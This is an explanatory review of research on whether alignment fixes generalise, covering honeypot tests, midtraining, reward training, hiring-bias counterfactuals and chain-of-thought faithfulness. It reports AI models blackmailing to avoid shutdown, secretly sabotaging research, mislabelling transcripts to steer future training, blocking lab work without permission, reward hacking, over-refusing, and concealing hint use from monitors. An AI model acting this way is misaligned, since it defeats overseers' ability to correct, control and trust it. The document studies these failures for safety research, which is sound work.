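In the classic demonstration, *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together* (2019), McCoy, Min and Linzen fine-tuned BERT, an early language model, 100 times to judge whether one sentence implies another. They used the same examples each time, changing only their order and the starting weights of the final classifier. All 100 models scored between 83.6% and 84.8% on MNLI, a standard test of this skill.

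The researchers then tested the models on HANS, a set of sentence pairs designed to detect shortcuts. One shortcut is to assume that a sentence implies any other sentence made from the same words. It often works, but "The doctor visited the lawyer" does not imply "The lawyer visited the doctor". On pairs with the subject and object swapped like this, the models' accuracy ranged from 0% to 66%. Guessing would give 50%, so a score near zero suggests that a model used the shortcut rather than guessed. On pairs where the shortcuts gave the right answer, every model averaged at least 93%.

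In this case, the difference in behaviour matched a difference inside the models. *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) describes follow-up work which found that the models that did well on HANS and those that failed lie in separate "basins" of the loss landscape. Roughly, if a researcher gradually changed the weights of a model in one group into those of a model in the other, some of the models in between would perform worse than either.

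The BERT results also show why comparing one treated model with one untreated model can mislead. On the swapped sentences, the standard deviation between runs was 17 points. The difference between two models trained the same way therefore has a standard deviation of about 24 points (17 × √2), even though their MNLI scores are almost identical. A stress test can therefore need more training runs than the benchmark.

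### Two fixes with the same benchmark score

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, has published a more recent example that involves an alignment intervention. In 2025 it reported that models from several companies sometimes did serious harm when they acted as agents in invented scenarios. In one scenario, a model reads in company emails that an employee is about to shut it down and is having an affair. Some models blackmailed the employee.

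In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) describe several attempts to fix this in Claude Sonnet 4. They measured success on three "honeypots", scenarios that tempt a model to blackmail somebody, sabotage research or frame somebody for a crime.

| Extra training data | Tokens (word-pieces) | Average misaligned behaviour on the honeypots |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 22% |
| Similar scenarios in which the model declines the bait | 30 million | 15% |
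| Similar scenarios in which it also reasons about its values | 30 million | about 3% |
| More of the same, with reasoning | 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice to users who face ethical dilemmas | 3 million | about 1% |

The researchers first had Claude invent training scenarios with the same structure as the honeypots used in the test, and kept about 10,000 transcripts in which the model behaved well. Training on these reduced the rate of misbehavior only to 15%. For the next version, they added instructions to the prompt that encouraged ethical reflection, collected the answers, and deleted the instructions before training. The model behaved well in all of these examples too, but it explained why more often, and training on them reduced the rate to about 3%.

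The "difficult advice" data is much less like the test. The user faces the dilemma, and the model only gives advice in a chat, without using any tools. Yet 3 million tokens of this data worked as well as 85 million tokens of honeypots. (The introduction to the post rounds the resulting 1% down to zero.)

The two interventions look equally good on the honeypots alone. Kutasov and colleagues also compared the models on an older version of Anthropic's automated alignment assessment, which covers a broader range of misbehaviour. The model trained on difficult advice did best overall, ahead of both the 30-million-token and the 85-million-token honeypot models.

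This comparison is informative because both models scored about 1% on the honeypot benchmark. If the other model had scored 15%, the advice model's better result on the assessment could have reflected only a larger improvement of the same kind. With the benchmark scores matched, the difference on the assessment is evidence about how far each improvement generalises.

The match is imperfect, though, because at rates near 1% the advice model may have had a larger margin that the score did not capture. A cleaner comparison would stop both kinds of training at an intermediate rate, such as 10%, where the test can still detect differences.

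The two datasets also differ in how their answers were produced. Claude rewrote every answer in the advice data to fit Anthropic's constitution, a document that describes how Claude should think and behave, while the honeypot answers came from added instructions and filtering. Without the rewriting, the advice data reduced misaligned behaviour only to 19%. The comparison therefore shows that one dataset generalised better than the other, but it doesn't establish that its dissimilarity to the test was the reason.

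Anthropic's released models fit the same pattern. Claude Sonnet 4.5 received honeypot training and had a blackmail rate near zero, but it misbehaved in unfamiliar situations far more often than Claude Opus 4.5 and the Claude 4.6 models, which did not receive that training. The models also differ in many other ways, so this comparison is weaker evidence than the experiment.

Kutasov and colleagues suspect that the advice data works because it teaches ethical reasoning and not only correct answers. They say they lack a full mechanistic explanation for why documents about the constitution teach it better than the same material in chat form, or for what makes fictional stories about well-behaved AIs effective. They also can't fully explain why later training improved the model's recall of the constitution without improving its answers to open-ended questions about its values.

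### Holding the training data fixed

Another way to study generalisation is to give two models identical examples and vary something else. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) midtrained two copies of a Llama model on documents that explained the same cheese preferences in different ways. Midtraining is a stage between the initial training on a huge body of text and later fine-tuning. In one set of documents, the reason for preferring cream cheese to Brie was that it is affordable, and in the other, that it is American.

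Both copies then received the same fine-tuning on cheese preferences. Afterward, the first preferred cheaper options in art, transport and fashion, while the second took more pro-American positions on economic and cultural questions. The result held on average over four training seeds. A test about cheese could not have distinguished the two models, because both explanations predict the same answers.

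The method also worked on honeypots like Anthropic's. Midtraining on a document about self-preservation, followed by fine-tuning on ordinary conversations, reduced misaligned behaviour from 68% to 5% in one Qwen model and from 54% to 7% in another. Neither stage alone reduced it nearly as much. But with enough fine-tuning data that included written reasoning, the second model's rate fell close to zero with or without midtraining. At that point the test was a saturated benchmark, and Li and colleagues say harder evaluations are needed.

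Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, tested how robust this kind of steering is. They midtrained a model on documents about fictional shipping clerks who assign work according to a charter. They then fine-tuned it on 8,192 assignments in which the charter and the lowest price favoured the same crew. In new cases where the two conflicted, the model followed the charter 90% of the time. When they replaced 164 of the fine-tuning examples (2%) with ones in which the cheaper crew got the work although the charter favoured another, the rate fell to 13%.

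In ordinary conversation, however, the two models answered questions about the charter with similar accuracy and endorsed it at similar rates. A benchmark of such questions would have missed a nearly complete reversal in behaviour. Most of these experiments used one seed per condition, but the sensitivity to conflicting examples appeared in three models of different sizes. Baines and colleagues also cite experiments at OpenAI in which the effects of midtraining tended to disappear after the model was trained to reason.

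OpenAI's researchers have had more success with reinforcement learning, in which a model produces answers and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. In *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues replaced 5% of a model's usual reinforcement learning data with conversations in which the model was rewarded for traits such as truthfulness, fairness and openness to correction. They compared it with a model that received the same amount of training on the usual data alone. The model trained with the added conversations did better on 44 of 53 separate evaluations, and its average across all 53 was 9.1 percentage points higher. After correction for multiple comparisons, 30 of the improvements and 3 of the declines were significant.

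In their strictest test of generalisation, all the special conversations were about health. The resulting model improved on 17 of 19 evaluations unrelated to health. On one set of impossible coding tasks, for example, it avoided cheating in 40.0% of cases, up from 13.6%.

Another control model was trained on the same multi-domain conversations but rewarded for general helpfulness instead of the beneficial traits. It did not improve significantly on any of ten evaluations, while the model trained with the original reward improved significantly on seven. The improvements therefore seem to come from the original reward, not merely from exposure to conversations about difficult situations.

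The researchers also checked some simpler explanations. On the alignment evaluations, the trained model refused 23.9% of the time, compared with 13.2% for the comparison model. But on prompts that neither model refused, the trained model still did better on 19 of 20 evaluations. Its scores in science, mathematics and coding did not fall. It also did better on 14 of 16 evaluations built from real use of OpenAI's products, which makes it less likely that the model was only recognising tests. The average gain on these was smaller, at 3.6 points. The published error bars cover variation between test samples but not between training runs.

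### Looking for failures in new settings

Once developers know about a test, they can train against it, deliberately or not, and researchers have to look elsewhere. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 0% on Anthropic's agentic misalignment tests. Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, then searched for new failures in recent models from six companies. They invented workplaces, had another AI system play the people in them, and read the transcripts. They found four kinds of failure:

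- secretly sabotaging research that the model objected to
- helping a company founder to conceal fraud
- mislabelling transcripts to influence how other models would be trained
- coaching an employee to reveal confidential information

Some Claude models that had largely stopped blackmailing still misbehaved in other scenarios. In a scenario where an AI lab plans training that the model has objected to, Opus 4.5 blocked or changed the work without permission in 8 of 20 runs, though it told the team each time. The later Opus 4.8 mislabelled transcripts in 74.4% of cases when told that honest labels would train future models to stop refusing on ethical grounds. With the same transcripts but the opposite consequence, the rate fell to 3.3%.

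The most dramatic result was that Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro secretly sabotaged the training in 11 of 20 runs, but Gemini did not receive Anthropic's fix, so this is no evidence about whether the fix generalised. The Claude failure rates do not estimate how often the models misbehave in ordinary use, because Lynch and colleagues searched deliberately for failures and adjusted scenarios until they found some. The rates are also imprecise, since eight failures in 20 runs give a 95% interval from 22% to 61%. The comparison shows that serious failures remain, but it covers only Claude models from Opus 4.5 onwards, and older models might have failed even more often in the same scenarios.

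Searching by hand also depends on somebody imagining the right scenario. Pope, Thibodeau and colleagues (2026), in *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models*, automated part of the search. Their method compares a model before and after an intervention in four steps:

1. It sorts a large bank of prompts into groups by topic and collects answers from both models.
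2. For each group, a language model reads about 20 pairs of answers and proposes a description of how the two models differ.
3. A second language model receives the description and new answers from the same group, without being told which model wrote them, and scores how well each answer fits the description of either model.
4. A statistical test checks whether the scores separate the two models, with a correction for the number of descriptions tested.

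The second and third steps use different prompts because a language model that reads enough answers can always find some apparent difference, and testing it on the same answers would make a chance difference look real. Hiding which model wrote each answer prevents the second language model from simply agreeing with the description.

To test the method, Pope and colleagues gave a model hidden instructions to adopt one of 36 personas. In every run, at least one of the validated descriptions matched the persona, even though the search excluded prompts written for that persona. They then examined a Llama model after a technique called ROME had edited ten facts in its weights. The model's scores on yes-or-no personality questions had barely changed, but its longer answers often drifted to Albania, Belarus or the Soviet Union. One of the edited facts concerned Albania's capital, Tirana.

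The same paper also compares a model with a version trained to forget Harry Potter. On personality prompts, none of the 135 proposed descriptions passed the test, which suggests that the method does not readily report differences that don't exist. On prompts that asked for text about particular people and things, an average of 10 out of 50 passed, mostly because the altered model gave vaguer or less accurate answers. The effect was small. Given a random answer from each model, the scores rank the two correctly about 59% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

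A description counts as validated if it helps tell the models apart, so parts of it may still be wrong. The method can find only differences that its prompts bring out in typical answers, so it may miss rare failures. Attributing a difference to an intervention's safety content also requires running the same search on a model from a control training run.

### When a failure shows that a fix is local

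If an intervention works on the benchmark but fails on a stress test, the fix is probably local. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) gives several clear examples. Earlier research found that training a model on a narrow kind of bad behaviour, such as writing insecure code, can make it misbehave on unrelated subjects. The paper tests three proposed remedies: mixing in harmless data, training on good examples afterwards, and adding a prompt during training that makes the bad behaviour seem acceptable.

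All three could make a model look safe on the usual questions. In one experiment, the researchers trained GPT-4o on recipes, 20% of which were fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient. The model gave no misaligned answers to a set of general questions, but 8.7% of its answers were misaligned when a user complained of boredom on a fishing trip instead of a road trip. In another experiment, 90% of the training data was insecure code and the rest was helpful conversation. Misaligned answers stayed below 0.4% on the standard questions but reached 25.0% when the prompt asked for answers in the form of Python code.

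A researcher has to rule out lost capability before concluding that such a fix is local. A model may fail in an unfamiliar setting because it no longer understands the task, and an automated judge may then rate its answers unsafe, as with the single-letter replies that Vishnubhotla and colleagues found. Dubiński and colleagues checked for this with TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common misconceptions. The model trained on poisonous recipes scored as well as the original, so a general loss of ability does not explain its answers about fishing.

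The kind of mistake a model makes also helps show whether it still relies on the old feature. If it does, it should make the particular mistakes that feature predicts, rather than the many sorts expected from a confused model. The BERT models that scored near 0% on swapped sentences made the predicted mistake almost every time.

A researcher must also check that the new prompt does not cause failures by itself. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on insecure code that users had requested for teaching. When the prompt mentioned a class and a legitimate purpose, 7.1% of the model's answers to unrelated questions were misaligned. Models trained on secure code gave almost no misaligned answers with the same prompt, so the failures came from the training and not just from the wording.

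A local fix can still be useful. After GPT-4o had learned to write insecure code, 10,000 examples of good behaviour reduced its misaligned answers to 0.41% even with the Python format. That is about ten times the rate on the standard questions, but far below the rate before the fix. The stress test shows that some of the old behaviour remains, and the failure rate indicates how much it matters in practice.

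### When a success has another explanation

A good result on a stress test can mislead too, because an intervention may cover more situations without teaching the model the intended principle. Kutasov and colleagues attribute the original blackmail largely to safety training that consisted almost entirely of chats without tools. When they added tool descriptions to those chats, behaviour on the honeypots improved faster, even though the tools were never useful for the task. The model may have learned only that its usual rules also apply when tools are present.

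Li and colleagues compared the two routes directly by expanding a document of five rules with either explanations of the values behind them or many detailed subrules. Both versions reduced misaligned behaviour, but explanations were better at preventing models from reinterpreting their safety rules to justify harm. In one model, the rate of such reinterpretation fell from 20% to 2% with explanations and to 12% with subrules. A low overall rate of misaligned behaviour on the honeypots would not show whether a model had learned the values or a longer list of rules.

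A better test leaves some rules out of the demonstrations. Baines and colleagues used a charter with seven clauses, and in one experiment the fine-tuning examples demonstrated only five. Midtraining on the whole charter raised compliance with the other two from 19% to 53% in the largest model, and from 26% to 37% in a smaller one. The improvement shrank when the researchers replaced examples of those two clauses in the midtraining documents with general descriptions, so some of the apparent generalisation from principles had depended on those examples.

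Even success across many contexts may not last through further training. Models that learn to reward hack, which means exploiting flaws in a task's scoring instead of doing the task, can become misaligned more broadly. Telling them during training that this behaviour is acceptable can prevent the spread. In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) tried to teach a Llama model the same idea beforehand, with about 56,000 documents that described reward hacking as a useful way to find flaws.

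The model passed the usual tests of whether it had absorbed the idea. It expressed the idea in related contexts, defended it in debate and kept to it under hostile prompts. The researchers then trained it on coding tasks that it could cheat on. The four resulting models scored between 0.37 and 0.55 on a combined misalignment scale from 0 to 1, whereas five models trained without the documents scored between 0.25 and 0.36. A permutation test gave p = 0.008, the smallest value possible with four runs against five. The documents changed what the model said about reward hacking but did not have the intended effect on later learning, and they may have made the misalignment worse. Further training can therefore expose differences that new prompts miss.

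All these inferences depend on how much a test differs from the training data, which researchers usually judge by eye. Anthropic's difficult advice data differs from the honeypots in format and in who faces the dilemma. But in both, someone could reach a reasonable goal by breaking rules or evading oversight, and the researchers designed the advice data with the original failure in mind. Jagadeesh and colleagues acknowledge a similar doubt about their own results. A coding test and a test of honesty may look very different and still depend on the same general tendency not to deceive.

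Their data suggest one possible measure. Across a range of OpenAI models, scores on their beneficial traits correlated at 0.84 with scores on DeceptionBench, a test of deception, while the average correlation between two alignment evaluations was about 0.1. An improvement on DeceptionBench is therefore less surprising than one on a test whose past scores were unrelated to the trained traits. Researchers could report this correlation beside each improvement, although it would be imprecise if calculated from only a few models. *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations* (2026) instead represents training data by the values it expresses, which might let researchers compare those values with the ones a test involves.

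No single measure of distance is likely to be enough, because it also matters which features change. A question about a fishing trip is barely further from ordinary conversation than one about a road trip, but it exposed the model trained on poisonous recipes because it shared one feature, fish, with the harmful part of the training data.

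## What do inputs that differ in one feature show?

Once a researcher suspects that a particular feature matters, as fish did for the model trained on poisonous recipes, the most direct test is to change that feature and nothing else. Two inputs that differ in one feature are a counterfactual pair. The effect of the feature is the difference it makes to the probability of some output:

effect = P(output | feature present) − P(output | feature absent)

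Suppose a model recommends an interview for 60% of a set of résumés under one name and for 52% of the same résumés under another. The effect of the name is 8 percentage points.

A counterfactual pair measures a model's dependence on a feature chosen in advance, whereas after a failed stress test the researcher may have to work out which unusual feature caused the failure. Both inputs in the pair can be ordinary, and the researcher doesn't need to know the right answer. For example, changing a candidate's name should not change a model's decision about whether to interview them, whether or not they deserve an interview. Researchers can also combine the two methods by placing counterfactual pairs in unfamiliar settings.

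### The effect before and after training

In an invented example, a model answers exam questions with 98% accuracy both before and after training meant to make it less deferential to users. Researchers then repeat the questions with an added remark from the user that suggests a wrong answer.

| | Errors without the cue | Errors with the cue | Effect of the cue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 2% | 30% | 28 points |
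| After training | 2% | 8% | 6 points |

The change in the effect is a difference of differences: (8 − 2) − (30 − 2) = −22 points. The benchmark could not detect this change because its questions contained no cue.

Errors with the cue fell from 30% to 8%, which is the same 22 points, but only because errors without the cue stayed at 2%. If the training had also taught the model some facts, errors would have fallen with or without the cue, and subtracting the errors without the cue would remove that part of the drop. The effect of a control training run can be subtracted in the same way. If control training reduced the cue's effect by 8 points, from 28 to 20, only 14 of the 22 points would be due to the content of the real training.

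Each of the four error rates adds noise. With 200 questions, the 95% interval around the 22 points is about ±8 points if we treat the rates as independent, and a paired analysis can often narrow it.

Percentage points can also mislead when a model makes very few errors. Suppose every question has the same margin, and training adds 2 nats to it without changing how far the cue lowers it. Errors fall from 2% to 0.3% without the cue and from 30% to 5.5% with it. The cue's effect shrinks from 28 points to about 5, although it still lowers the margin by the same amount. Such a uniform increase in margin can't explain the results in the table, where errors without the cue did not change and the cue's effect on the log-odds fell from about 3.0 nats to 1.4. Reporting both scales helps to distinguish a model that relies less on a cue from one that is only more confident in its answers.

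### Hiring decisions in simple and realistic prompts

Economists have long tested employers for discrimination by sending them identical résumés under different names. Karvonen and Marks gave language models a similar test with 111 real résumés from IT workers. They varied the names and pronouns to signal that the candidate was Black or White and male or female, and asked the models whether to offer an interview. Every prompt included one of four instructions against bias, and the main results average over the four.

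The instructions kept gaps in interview rates close to zero in simple prompts, but not after the researchers added realistic details, such as a description of the company's culture from its careers page or an instruction to accept only the top 10% of candidates. With text from Meta's page, the gap between Black and White candidates rose from 2 points to 11 in Mistral Small, an open model. GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash had gaps of 6 to 9 points. The gaps reached about 12 points in the main results and consistently favoured Black candidates over White ones and women over men.

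The gaps were hard to predict. The gap disappeared when the three commercial models had to write out their reasoning before answering, but it came back when the prompt demanded a highly selective choice. Karvonen and Marks suspected that the diversity language on Meta's page was responsible, but the gaps stayed about the same size after they deleted it.

They then edited the activations of four open models. They computed a race direction and a gender direction from a separate set of invented scenarios, so the edit was not simply fitted to the résumés. While a model read a résumé, they moved its activations to the neutral midpoint along both directions. The gaps typically fell below 1 point and always below 2.5, even in the realistic prompts.

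The edit also reduced accuracy on MMLU, a general knowledge exam, by only 0.1 points in Mistral Small but by 3.7 in Gemma-3 12B. In a realistic setting, it raised the share of candidates that Gemma-3 12B accepted from 53.5% to 67.0%. Correcting bias, which Karvonen and Marks consider the main cause of such shifts, can't explain all of this 13.5-point increase. With groups of equal size, closing even a 12-point gap by raising the lower group's acceptance rate would increase the average by only 6 points. The edit therefore seems to have removed most of the dependence on race and gender while also making this model more lenient.

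A model's responses to inputs with race and gender removed are a better target than equal rates alone. *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models* (2026) used such inputs to test instructions like "ignore race and gender". The instructions mostly reduced the biases but moved the models' responses further from those they gave when the information was removed, so a smaller gap between groups does not show that a model now decides as it would without knowing the group.

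### What later hiring studies found

In *Biases in the Blind Spot*, Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) tested seven models on the same résumé data with an automated search for influential features. They again found preferences for women and for candidates with Black-sounding names, each in five of the seven models. The effects were smaller, at 3 to 5 points, which they attribute to the models' written reasoning. They call these figures lower bounds because their strict statistical tests discard borderline results. This is a good reason to think the search missed some biases, but not that the reported effects are too small. Keeping only significant results, and stopping some tests as soon as they reach significance, tends to exaggerate the effects that remain.

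The direction of the bias can depend on the wording of the job advertisement. *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) found that inclusive language led models to favour non-White candidates, whereas language about cultural fit put them at a disadvantage.

To study where these preferences come from, Wang, Shen and Thaler (2026), in *AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability*, used a difference of differences across ten pairs of models. Each pair had a pretrained model and a version later trained to follow instructions and human preferences. The later training increased the advantage of female candidates by 396%, the advantage of Black candidates by 413%, and the penalty for disabled candidates by 152%. Across all the models with this training, women were selected 13% more often than otherwise identical men, Black candidates 8% more often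 than White ones, and disabled candidates 6% less often than others.

The percentages are so large partly because the original models barely responded to anything in a candidate's profile. The same training raised the weight they gave to qualifications by 235% to 352%, so gender and race became somewhat more important relative to qualifications, and disability became less important. The comparison is good evidence that the later training as a whole amplified the preferences, but without control training runs, it can't separate the effect of material about fairness from the effect of learning to follow instructions.

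### Finding the feature that matters

Hiring researchers know which features to vary because human employers discriminate by them. For most behaviour, nobody knows in advance. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, built a system called CHIVE to search for the relevant features automatically. It has four steps:

1. The model under study answers tens of thousands of prompts, mostly from real conversations, 30 times each.
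2. Another language model reads the answers and picks out unexpected behaviour.
3. An AI agent proposes causes and tests them with 5 to 15 edits to the prompt, measuring how often the behaviour occurs after each edit.
4. A separate judge model scores how well the experiments support the proposed explanation.

In one case, Gemma-3-27B had to explain a program containing a function, randomNum(max, min), that adds its second input to a random number. The model misstated the range of possible results in 26 of 30 answers. When the inputs were renamed a and b, it made this mistake in only 1 of 30. Names such as "upper" and "lower" also led to the error, so the model seems to have relied on what the names suggested instead of working through the arithmetic.

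CHIVE has produced thousands of such investigations, at roughly $1 to $2 each with a leading model as the investigator. It is suited to detecting large effects. With 30 responses per prompt, the 95% interval for a difference between two rates near 50% is about ±25 points, so the method would usually miss a 10-point gap on a single résumé. Hiring studies can detect smaller gaps because they average over many résumés.

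Karvonen and colleagues used these experiments to test three tools that make activations readable: activation oracles and natural-language autoencoders, which describe activations in words, and sparse autoencoders. A predictor, usually Claude Opus 4.8, read a conversation and judged whether a proposed edit would change the model's behaviour. The correct answer was yes if the edit had changed the rate of the behaviour by at least 50 points and no if it had changed it by 15 or less. Some predictors could also consult one of the tools up to five times.

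None of the tools improved the predictions. This result held for two models under study and three families of predictor, and it still held after Claude Fable 5 spent a night looking for better ways to use the tools. The tools' output usually described both the feature and the behaviour but seldom connected them. The causal link appeared explicitly in the natural-language autoencoder's output for only 0.6% of the edits that changed the behaviour.

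The researchers give several reasons not to dismiss the tools. Anyone who can run the model can see what an edit does by trying it, but developers mostly use these tools for questions they cannot check this way, such as whether a model privately recognised a test. In a summary for Anthropic's alignment blog, Karvonen and colleagues add that most of the behaviour in CHIVE is simple, and that more sophisticated behaviour, such as writing code to fool a grader, may have clearer internal representations. Developers also often use the tools to learn what a model believed, which differs slightly from learning what caused its behaviour. The test excluded methods that alter activations, because these come close to running the experiment. Some effects may also be impossible to predict, so nobody knows how well the best possible predictor would do.

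The same kinds of tools did help in earlier tests, where researchers had trained a secret or an odd habit into a model and the tools could reveal a concept that appeared nowhere in the prompt. In CHIVE, the cause is usually a feature of the prompt that the predictor can already see, and the difficulty is identifying it as the cause. Karvonen and colleagues conclude that causal claims based on such tools are only suggestive until experiments confirm them. For an alignment intervention, that means running the same edited prompts on the model before and after the intervention whenever a suitable edit exists.

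### Can a model's written reasoning serve as evidence?

Many models write out their reasoning, often called a chain of thought, before they answer. Researchers can't simply rely on this text to learn whether the model used a candidate's race or a user's suggestion. They can check by comparing the model's answers to counterfactual pairs, which are inputs that differ only in that feature.

Karvonen and Marks examined 63 résumés on which Claude 4 Sonnet changed its decision when the name changed. The model's reasoning never mentioned race or gender. In one pair, it accepted "Tamika Williams" on the grounds that skills from a military career would transfer to a technology company, and rejected "Todd Baker", who had the same career, partly for being too military. Either explanation would look sensible to someone who read only that one.

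Most tests of written reasoning plant a hint in a question, such as a remark that a professor favours answer B. If the model switches to B, researchers check whether it disclosed the hint's influence. Dhoot, Hao and Roe (2026), in *CoTs remain monitorable when being unfaithful requires computation*, ran this test on eleven models with questions that each model could usually answer correctly. All the models followed simple hints more often than chance would explain, often without saying so. The rate at which they followed hints without disclosing it was 3 to 38 percentage points above the no-hint baseline, lowest for two open models and highest for GPT-5.5.

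When the hint was a puzzle that the model had to solve to find the suggested answer, the rate at which most models followed it without disclosing it fell close to the baseline. This may be because a model that needs written steps to decode a hint can't easily use it without disclosing it. But the models may also have been unable to solve some puzzles, or less likely to follow a hint after reasoning about it, and the experiment doesn't distinguish between these explanations. The models also tended to disclose hints that they could have decoded without writing anything, which suggests that disclosure is partly a habit, and further training might remove it.

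How often a model follows hints is separate from how often it conceals doing so. Gemini 3 Flash followed simple hints most often but concealed this at only an average rate, while GPT-5.5 concealed the most and followed hints only moderately often. Preference training moved the two rates in opposite directions in OLMo-3, a model whose developers published its intermediate versions. It made the model follow hints less often, but conceal its use of them more often when it did follow them. Counting only the cases where the model admitted using a hint would therefore overstate how much the hints' influence had fallen.

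The final answer is usually even less informative. In *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026), open models changed their answers in response to hints in 10,506 cases. In 55.4% of these, the reasoning referred to the hint but the final answer did not, and in 11.8% neither did. The figures also depend on the scoring method. In *Lie to Me* (2026), models acknowledged hints in 69.7% of cases according to one automated classifier and 82.6% according to another. For many of the newest commercial models, outsiders can read only a summary of the reasoning, which may omit the model's acknowledgment of a hint.

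*Did the Model Use That?* (Zhou, Sang and colleagues, 2026) provides more recent figures on final answers. Models were asked to end each answer by naming any information it depended on. A user's suggestion counted as influential if the model gave the suggested answer, but did so at most once in four attempts without the suggestion. Nine of eleven leading models acknowledged influential suggestions in only 1% to 31% of cases, including 10% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 17% for GPT-6.1-sol. GPT-5 mini acknowledged 71% of them, but it also acknowledged 65% of the suggestions that had made no difference, so its acknowledgements are almost no evidence that a suggestion mattered.

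Training can make a model more accurate at reporting whether a suggestion influenced its answer. Zhou and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B to do this, using examples labelled by removing the suggestion and asking again. The average of its accuracy on influential and non-influential suggestions rose from 49%, about chance, to 86%. But its dependence on suggestions barely changed: a wrong suggestion still turned a correct answer into an incorrect one in 18% of cases, compared with 19% before. An alignment intervention could also change a model's dependence on a feature without changing its reports, or stop the model from mentioning a feature it still uses.

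Karvonen and colleagues found no sign that the two models they tested had access to facts about their own workings that outsiders lack. They trained Qwen3-8B and a Llama model to predict how prompt edits would affect either their own behaviour or each other's. Given the same training data, each model predicted the other's behaviour as well as the other predicted its own.

Written reasoning is still useful for catching misconduct. OpenAI focuses on "monitorability", roughly whether a reader can follow what the model is doing, and considers full faithfulness too strict and hard or impossible to measure. A reader who knows that 2 × 2 = 4 can still follow reasoning that skips that step. But a claim that the mechanism changed needs a higher standard, because the omitted step may be the one in dispute. When the reasoning mentions a feature, that is a good reason to test the feature with counterfactual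 pairs, and the same pairs are still necessary if the reasoning stops mentioning it after training.

### Edits that change more than one feature

All these tests assume that the edit changed only the intended feature. This is hard to ensure in text, because a first name may suggest age or social class as well as race. Karvonen and Marks had the same problem when they signalled race through colleges instead of names. They gave candidates an affiliation with either a historically Black college (Howard or Morehouse) or a predominantly White one (Georgetown or Emory). The colleges are broadly comparable but may still differ in prestige and academic focus.

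The models favoured candidates from historically Black colleges, and moving activations to the midpoint along the race and gender directions greatly reduced the gap. Those directions came from material that signalled race in other ways, which suggests that the models were responding at least partly to race. Prestige could still have had a smaller effect.

Automated edits need similar care. Arcuschin and colleagues used one language model to write their edits and another to check them, and discarded 42% of the candidate features because the edits were poor or changed something else. They also signalled gender by changing pronouns, first names or phrases such as "male Director". If edits that change the same intended feature have different side effects but produce the same result, any one side effect is less likely to explain that result.

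*RATE* (2024) proposes another correction. When a language model rewrites a negative film review as a positive one, it may also correct the grammar or change the tone. *RATE* therefore has the model rewrite the positive version as a negative one again, and compares the two rewrites. Since the model has rewritten both versions, much of the unintended change should cancel out.

Researchers can also include edits that should make no difference, such as replacing one White-sounding male name with another. If these edits change as many decisions as replacing a White-sounding name with a Black-sounding one, the model may be sensitive to small changes in wording rather than to race.

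### Effects that cancel in an average

A feature can strongly affect individual decisions and still have an average effect of zero. Suppose that changing the name on 1,000 résumés turns 50 rejections into acceptances and 50 acceptances into rejections. The acceptance rate is unchanged, but the name may have decided the outcome for 100 candidates. Arcuschin and colleagues would not count this as bias, because they rely on McNemar's test, which detects only a net change.

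Some of the 100 changes may be random. To find out, a researcher can submit each résumé many times under each name and estimate the effect for each one separately. Reporting results by subgroup also helps. In *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs*, the wording of the advertisement reversed the racial bias, so an average over both kinds of advertisement could suggest that race hardly mattered.

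A model can also favour a group in one output and disadvantage it in another. *Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models* (Gerszberg, Hamori and Lo, 2026) found that older models, including GPT-3.5 and LLaMA 2, were on average more likely to hire women than men with the same résumé, but most of the models offered women less pay. Someone who tested only hiring decisions would conclude that these models favoured women, and an intervention that equalised hiring rates could leave the pay gap intact.

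### One effect, several internal routes

Even a perfect counterfactual pair shows only that the output depends on the input feature. In the invented example, the cue's effect fell from 28 points to 6, and three different mechanisms could produce exactly the same error rates. The trained model may no longer represent the user's suggestion at all. It may represent the suggestion without using it to choose an answer. Or it may still compute a push towards the suggested answer that another part of the network now mostly offsets, which is called suppression.

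A model can likewise treat groups equally in its output while representing them differently inside. In a hiring test described in *Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?*, hiring rates did not differ significantly between demographic groups. But the activations contained a signal for the candidate's expertise that did differ between groups, and altering this signal changed how many people the models hired. The difference may have been too small to change many decisions, or another influence may have cancelled it, and the hiring rates are consistent with both explanations.

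Varying two features at once can narrow the possible explanations. Wang and colleagues varied candidates' qualifications along with their demographic group, and found two opposing patterns behind the models' overall preferences. After alignment training, models gave women, Black people and disabled people more credit for the same general skills, but penalised them more when the profile left out work experience. At average qualifications, the extra credit added 0.140 to the log-odds of hiring for women and only 0.037 for disabled candidates, while the penalties were similar, at 0.014 and 0.015. This helps to explain why the groups fare differently, and predicts that a woman with a sparse profile will benefit less from the model's general preference for women. Many internal computations could still combine group and qualifications this way.

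## What can be learned by reading a model's activations?

After debiasing, a model's activations can sometimes show whether it has stopped representing a candidate's gender or only stopped acting on it. If gender is still easy to read from the activations, the model has not erased it. Activations also vary even when every answer on a benchmark is correct, so they can reveal differences between models that all have perfect scores.

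### Probes, directions and features

To train a probe for gender, a researcher collects texts with known labels, such as biographies of women and men. The model reads each text, and the researcher records its activations at one layer and one position, often the last word. Each biography is now a list of numbers, a, with a label. A linear probe multiplies each number by a weight, adds up the results (written w·a) and converts the sum into a probability:

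P(woman) = 1/(1 + e^−(w·a + b))

Training the probe adjusts w and b until the probabilities fit the labels, and leaves the model unchanged. The researcher then measures the probe's accuracy on biographies left out of training.

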